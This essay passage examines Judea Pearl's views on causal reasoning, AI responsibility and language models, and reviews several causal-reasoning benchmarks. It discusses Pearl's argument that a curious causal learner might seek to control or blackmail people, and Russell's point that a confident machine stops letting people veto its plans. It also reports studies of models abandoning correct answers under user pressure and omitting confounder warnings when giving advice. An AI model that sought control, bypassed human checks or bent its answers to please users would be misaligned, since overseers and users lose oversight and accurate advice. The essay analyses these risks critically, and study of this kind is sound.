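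Pearl is right that machines need counterfactual reasoning to assign blame after the event, apologise or learn from a particular mistake. His case is weaker for choosing well beforehand, because knowing the effects of the available actions is often enough.

Researchers can now compare language models' judgements of responsibility with people's. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models to rate how responsible and how blameworthy people were in short stories. In one, a general orders a strike on either of two buildings, unaware that workers are inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building anyway. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human rating on a four-point scale 58 per cent of the time. Its rankings of the people within each story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the human rankings.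 The human ratings came from two psychology experts, and the researchers dropped every question on which they disagreed, so cases that divided the experts don't explain the gap. Models do better on simpler causal questions. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports correlations of up to about 0.85 between models' and people's estimates of how probable causes and effects are.

Even if machines and people agreed more closely about responsibility, they might still disagree about what to do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, some with extended reasoning and some without, a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking or smoking. On average, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42. But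 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while reasoning models did so 9.4 per cent of the time and non-reasoning models 24.7 per cent. The models mostly chose at random. When reasoning models rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside as unfair grounds for choosing.

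The models' answers may well be right, since ethicists disagree about whether patients' past behaviour should count against them. People and models agreed about responsibility but disagreed about who should get the kidney, so the disagreement must come from their values. People's ratings of responsibility barely changed with what patients knew or could have known about the risk. The models rated patients much less responsible if they could not have known, but made little distinction between those who knew and those who could easily have found out, which is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's standard of what someone should have known.

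### From curiosity to control

A month after *The Book of Why* came out, Pearl wrote in *Updates on The Book of Why* (2018) of his "optimism about what artificial intelligence can achieve". The book ends with a moral machine that resists temptation better than we do and from which we might learn justice.

By September 2023 Pearl had given up the idea that moral reasoning is enough to make AI safe. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told his co-author Mackenzie in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023). He had compared AI to teenagers, who think faster than their parents but usually turn out well if we educate them. He no longer trusted the comparison, because AI would be a hundred million times faster than us, and he said he did not know how to begin to speak about controlling it. Mackenzie asked whether regret could still equip a machine to make ethical judgements. Pearl replied that programmers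 would eventually use counterfactual logic to build in regret and responsibility, but that the machine might decide to dominate the world anyway.

In January 2026, Pearl told Sam Harris on the *Making Sense* podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* that he could not imagine an architecture that would assure alignment with our survival. He also said he saw no "computational impediments" to a machine that improves itself and takes over. He did not say that this was likely, and he dismissed estimates such as 5 or 20 per cent because nobody has a tool for predicting whether we could control such a machine.

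He gives his reason most fully in The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*:

1. A machine that learns causes for itself, rather than from what people have written, has to experiment. A baby in a crib shakes its toys to find out which ones make a noise.
2. It needs a drive to do this. Babies are restless until they feel in control of their surroundings. Monkeys, Pearl says, want bananas but aren't curious about how bananas grow, and he suggests that this is why they never did physics.
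3. People are part of the machine's surroundings, and they act in ways it does not control.
4. So the machine will try to control people too, unless something stops it. It might learn what we fear and blackmail us.
5. We could leave out the curiosity, but then we would not get human-like intelligence.

The first step follows from the mathematics, at least when a machine has no other source of causal assumptions. The second is a hypothesis about psychology, and the argument depends heavily on it. You have to shake a toy to learn whether it makes a noise, but you don't have to want power over it. The baby in Pearl's example goes back to its pacifier once it understands the toys. A machine that only wanted to understand people might likewise stop experimenting once it understood them, or might learn mostly by watching, though its experiments could do a lot of harm before it stopped. The argument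 gives good reason to think that a causal learner is not safe by default, but it doesn't establish that such a machine would seek domination.

The blackmail example is also a good reply to Pearl's claim that empathy follows from self-awareness, because a blackmailer has to understand other people's feelings. In 2018 he explained the origin of morality through children's play, saying that children defy their own intentions for fun, see what happens, and begin to take responsibility when they adjust themselves in response. He now sees the same playfulness as the danger. Even so, in the Peterman Pod interview he enjoyed the thought that a robot might turn out to be a just and almighty God, which he said he had never considered before.

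### Machines that are unsure what we want

Harris asked Pearl about a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* describes his worry about machines that do what we tell them rather than what we really want. In Harris's summary of the proposal, the machine's only goal should be to approximate what people want ever more closely, while always remaining uncertain whether it has succeeded.

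Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to us and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If it asks first, and we veto the plan whenever it is bad, the average is 6.

Pearl called Russell's idea "a nice frame" but saw nothing to stop a new species from bypassing the guidelines and playing. His objection holds if the guidelines are added to a machine that already has another goal. But Russell proposes making the satisfaction of people the machine's whole objective, so that it has no separate goal of playing. For his objection to hold here too, Pearl would need to show that intelligence always brings its own drive for control, or that training cannot reliably produce the objective Russell wants.

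Curiosity creates a problem for Russell's machine even without such a drive. The machine has to learn what people want, and the more it learns, the less it gains by asking. Once it is 99 per cent sure that a plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so if the delay from asking would lose 0.2, the machine will not ask. That is harmless if its confidence is justified, but if it has misunderstood us, it will go ahead without giving us a chance to object.

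## Do large language models overturn the argument?

Pearl and Mackenzie wrote in 2018 that machine learning had not left the bottom rung of the ladder. In September 2023 Mackenzie asked Pearl whether that was still true. By then Pearl had asked ChatGPT the firing-squad question: given that the prisoner is dead, what would have happened if the first soldier had not fired? The early replies were irrelevant, including a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still be dead, because the second soldier would have fired on the captain's signal. It correctly called this a case of overdetermination, and Pearl graded the answer A+.

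Pearl told Mackenzie that he had needed to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions, because he had overlooked the possibility that training text might contain causal information. He said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

### What the theorem assumed

Pearl conceded more than he needed to. His prediction about machine learning had failed, since ChatGPT, which was built largely by training it to predict text, had answered a counterfactual question. But the theorem behind the prediction is about a learner whose only input is observations of the variables in question, such as a table of who took a drug and who survived, whereas ChatGPT learned from text.

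The invented drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else, but nobody can work out its effect from the treatment and survival records alone. Suppose, however, that a language model's training text includes the sentence "When doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent survived," which reports the result of an intervention. A program that has learned only which words tend to follow which can complete that sentence correctly. It still learns by association, but the associations are between words that describe what happened when somebody acted.

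Pearl's prompts also supplied causal assumptions. The A+ answer restates the "additional information" that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill, which are the equations of the firing-squad model. Pearl's description ruled out a squad in which the second soldier has only blanks, which execution records could never do.

Fokoué argues that any system that learns only from observational data is provably restricted to the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder, a category in which he includes virtually all current language models. He says any apparent causal reasoning in these models must come from regularities in their training data. That may be so, but the training text includes causal claims and reports of experiments, and Fokoué exempts learners that have "supplementary causal knowledge" from this limit. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning,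 so their input is not purely observational.

Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that plays many games learns which of its moves tend to lead to checkmate, and this is knowledge about interventions. But Pearl said the program cannot infer anything about a move it has not tried, or work out the combined effect of two actions from their separate effects.

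Pearl is right that separate experiments do not in general determine a joint effect. If drug A raises the recovery rate from 50 to 70 per cent, and drug B does the same, the two together might cure 90 per cent of patients, or they might interact and cure only 30 per cent. But his claim about untried moves is too strong. Chess networks rate moves in positions they were not trained on, well enough to beat the best human players. Their ratings depend on the assumption that similar positions have similar values, which can be wrong, as can the assumptions in a causal diagram.

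### Borrowed world models

Pearl put his position more carefully in January 2026, when he said on Making Sense that language models summarise "world models" written by people. When a model answers a question about a treatment, it draws on what doctors concluded from hospital data, and those doctors already had a theory of the disease. Harris asked whether developers could feed in the hospital data as well. Pearl replied that the ladder's limit would then apply, and that more data and computing power would not remove it.

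This is true of raw data, but more text can add causal information, because the next document might report a trial. On The Peterman Pod, Pearl says that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder" because their input already contains information from the higher rungs, though it carries its writers' biases. This account is better than the one he gave in 2023 because it explains ChatGPT's success without requiring him to give up the theorem.

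He also has to reconcile this with his own maxim that faking intelligence is having it. In the same interview he explains that the maxim depends on causal reasoning being hard to fake. A program without a causal model would have to store the answer to every possible question, and the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 59,049 possible interventions, because an experimenter can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Pearl says language models avoid this problem because they "steal from the Internet".

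Pearl's critics can test this reply by giving a language model causal problems that a computer has just generated at random, so the answers have not been published. If the model can solve many of them, it isn't copying the answers, and by Pearl's maxim it has the ability to reason causally.

Pearl proposes testing whether a system can be an "automated scientist" when given raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and allowed to run some experiments. He thinks today's models would fail without access to what people have written, but he does not think machines in general would. When his host suggested that a fleet of robots could run experiments and feed the results back into a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what is missing. His proposal for human-level AI combines the statistical power of language models with the mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals.

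Basic Books released a revised edition of Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* on 20 October 2026, with a new preface and a summary of recent advances. The publisher still describes causal models as a "blueprint" for AI that can learn from its mistakes and take responsibility for them.

### Parrots and apprentices

The first evidence against Pearl came in 2023, when Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did well on tests of a range of causal tasks, such as deciding which of two named variables causes the other. Matej Zečević and colleagues replied the same year that such models may be "causal parrots". They argued that text contains correlations between statements of causal facts, and that a model can reproduce those statements without understanding what makes them true. For example, a model's output that altitude affects temperature, and not the other way round, may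 only repeat its training text.

People also get much of their causal knowledge from reading, and Pearl has never required that every arrow in a causal diagram come from an experiment. On The Peterman Pod, he says he needs no data to assert that the rooster's crow doesn't make the sun rise. He calls a language model an average of the judgements people have put on the internet, and sees both wisdom and danger in consulting it. So a language model could be useful to him even if it only repeats what people have written, because his methods need causal assumptions and it can suggest them.

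*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that language models should help people inspect data and choose methods, but should not supply arrows or causal conclusions. Otherwise a user cannot tell whether an arrow rests on evidence or on a mechanism the model made up. This advice fits Pearl's condition that somebody must be willing to defend a judgement before others rely on it.

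A more serious challenge to Pearl is that a machine might learn from text how to discover causes for itself. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies* (2023) that a system trained only by imitation can learn to experiment and then use what it finds. For example, a learner might study records of an expert with many different switchboards. Each time, the expert tries every switch and then uses the one that turned on the light. Given a new switchboard, the learner also tries every switch and discovers a connection that was in none of the records. The theorem allows this because the learner collects its own interventional data after training. Language models that work as agents, running code and reading the output, can also collect such data.

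The 2023 LessWrong post *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, on Pearl's revision, argues that a powerful learner can pick up causality from descriptions of causes, from its own actions, or from records of what other agents knew, did and saw happen. But records of what physicians prescribed and what happened next made the invented drug look good. Such records are safe to learn from only if they also show why the physicians chose as they did, or if the choices were random.

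One commenter on the post goes further and suggests that sufficiently detailed observation would be enough on its own, because the best predictor of the physical world would simulate its laws. This is partly right, since a film of the machinery between X and Y in the coin example might show whether anything passes from one to the other. But to get from the film to a law, the learner has to prefer simple laws to complicated ones that fit equally well. That preference is an assumption added to the data, and the theorem shows that a learner needs one.

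### Can models work out a counterfactual?

Many tests of counterfactual reasoning leave out its hardest step, inferring the hidden facts of the case from what happened. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) designed problems that require this step. In one, the solver must work out what eleven catering trays would have cost, given that six cost $353.88. Each tray is priced at $68, less 14 per cent, plus an unstated service fee.

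The discounted price of six trays is $350.88, so the fees come to $3.00, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93.1 per cent of such problems when the wording revealed the hidden number, but 68.6 per cent when it had to infer the number first.

Most of the problems used short computer programs instead. The model saw a program, the value of one input and the resulting output, but the value of another input was hidden. It had to say what the output would have been for a different value of the visible input. Several hidden values could often explain the same output, so an answer had to list every possible result to count as correct in the scores below.

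| Model | If-else programs (%) | Programs with three hidden inputs (%) | Programs with while loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning | 59.0 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

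Vashishtha and colleagues stress that accuracy for leading models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 25 to 40 per cent when the models had to infer the hidden input. Yet o4-mini solved three-quarters of the loop problems, and it could not have looked up the answers because the researchers had generated the programs themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since.

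The results also bear on Pearl's 2023 claim that ChatGPT "won't generalize" because it has no causal model into which it can fit new knowledge. He said a question about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad would need prompting from scratch. The small Qwen models were trained only on if-else programs. Those that copied a stronger model's reasoning got no better at loops, which is consistent with Pearl's claim. But those that learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer, improved on loops and on word problems like the catering one. The gain on loops was small in absolute terms, partly because the models often chose the right strategy but made arithmetic mistakes.

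None of these problems tests the theorem, because the program gives the model all the equations. *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026) came closer to Pearl's concern by giving a language model numerical evidence and asking it to choose between causal structures. The model reliably chose the right one when the variables had meaningful names. When the same numbers came with coded names, it often chose wrongly, though its explanations still sounded coherent. The model was probably relying on what it knew about the meaningful names, as the parrot theory would predict.

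### Knowing about confounders and mentioning them

A model can have learned a causal principle and still fail to apply it. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked five models whether claims about interventions were sound, and then challenged their answers. Most kept their answers when the user argued for a flawed claim. They did worse when the user merely expressed doubt and told them to rethink. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75.2 per cent of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 27.3 per cent. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, abandoned 12.7 per cent, and its accuracy fell only from 87.8 to 84.5 per cent.

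The doubt contained no new evidence, so a system that had derived its answer from a causal model would have had no reason to change it. But a person who understands the problem may also back down when someone objects confidently. Chang thinks much of the problem comes from how models respond to pressure rather than from missing causal knowledge.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found something similar in business advice. Okumura wrote six scenarios in which a correlation was too weak to support a causal claim. In one, a firm's staff spent 40 per cent less time writing reports after adopting AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) each answered every scenario ten times in an academic framing and ten times as advice to managers.

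Depending on the model, 91.7 to 100 per cent of answers in the academic framing included a warning about a specific problem such as a confounder, compared with 6.7 to 18.3 per cent in the advice framing. When the manager asked how to judge the evidence, 34 of 40 answers included the warning, but only 1 of 200 did when the manager wanted a recommendation or help in justifying one.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the setting, because the academic prompt asked for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships". Claude Opus 4.7 also did the scoring, although Okumura scored 50 of the answers by hand and agreed with it on 90 per cent. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in June. Still, the models could clearly identify confounders when prompted. After one further request to reconsider the advice from a causal perspective, the share of answers that included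 the warning was between 73.3 and 100 per cent, depending on the model.

Asking the model to think again made its answers worse in Chang's study and better in Okumura's. Chang's prompt cast doubt on answers that were mostly right, whereas Okumura's pointed to something the first answers had mostly left out. A manager who doesn't know to ask about confounders will act on the bad advice, while one who does know hardly needs the warning. Giving the model a better theory of causation would not help if it already has one and leaves it out of its answers.

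### Raw data and experiments

Pearl's test is hard to run literally with questions about patients and smoking, because nobody can remove what a trained model has already learned about them from text. But researchers can generate a causal system at random, give its variables meaningless names so that this knowledge doesn't help, and let the model observe the system or experiment on it. The model may still use what it learned from books about designing experiments, but human scientists learn from books too, and would fail a test that forbade it.

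*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is such a test. When GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, was given only observations of systems with six variables, it usually reached the right answer with a largely wrong picture of the system. It solved 92 per cent of the tasks, but its causal diagrams scored only 0.471 on a scale where 1 means finding every arrow and adding no false ones.

Part of this gap may be unavoidable. Different diagrams can generate identical observations, as the forward and backward chains show, and then even a perfect reasoner can only guess which is right. Experiments should help, and agents did produce better diagrams when they could combine experiments with observations, but even strong agents struggled with experiments alone. Yang and colleagues found that agents often stopped too early, and that making them check their conclusions for consistency helped.

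*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), released in November, tests agents that have a limited budget and must decide which experiments to run, how much to spend on each, what to do when results conflict, and when to stop. It traced 94.5 per cent of the agents' mistakes to how they designed experiments and the rest to the conclusions they drew.

The copying and common-cause models show how an agent can waste its budget on a badly chosen experiment. If it sets Y and watches X, it will see a fair coin flip in both models, however many times it repeats the experiment. If it instead sets X to 1 ten times, Y will be 1 every time in the copying model, but in the common-cause model this will happen in only about one in a thousand sets of ten trials. The models are then easy to tell apart, so the skill lies in choosing to set X.

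In 2023, Pearl said that a machine able to choose its next experiment and adjust its theory afterwards would eventually become smarter than scientists, but that no machine could yet make such adjustments. The agents in these tests choose experiments and revise their conclusions, so they have begun to do what he described, though not yet reliably. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, basic statistical tools substantially improved results across several families of models, but more advanced tools added little for models that lacked the basic skills.
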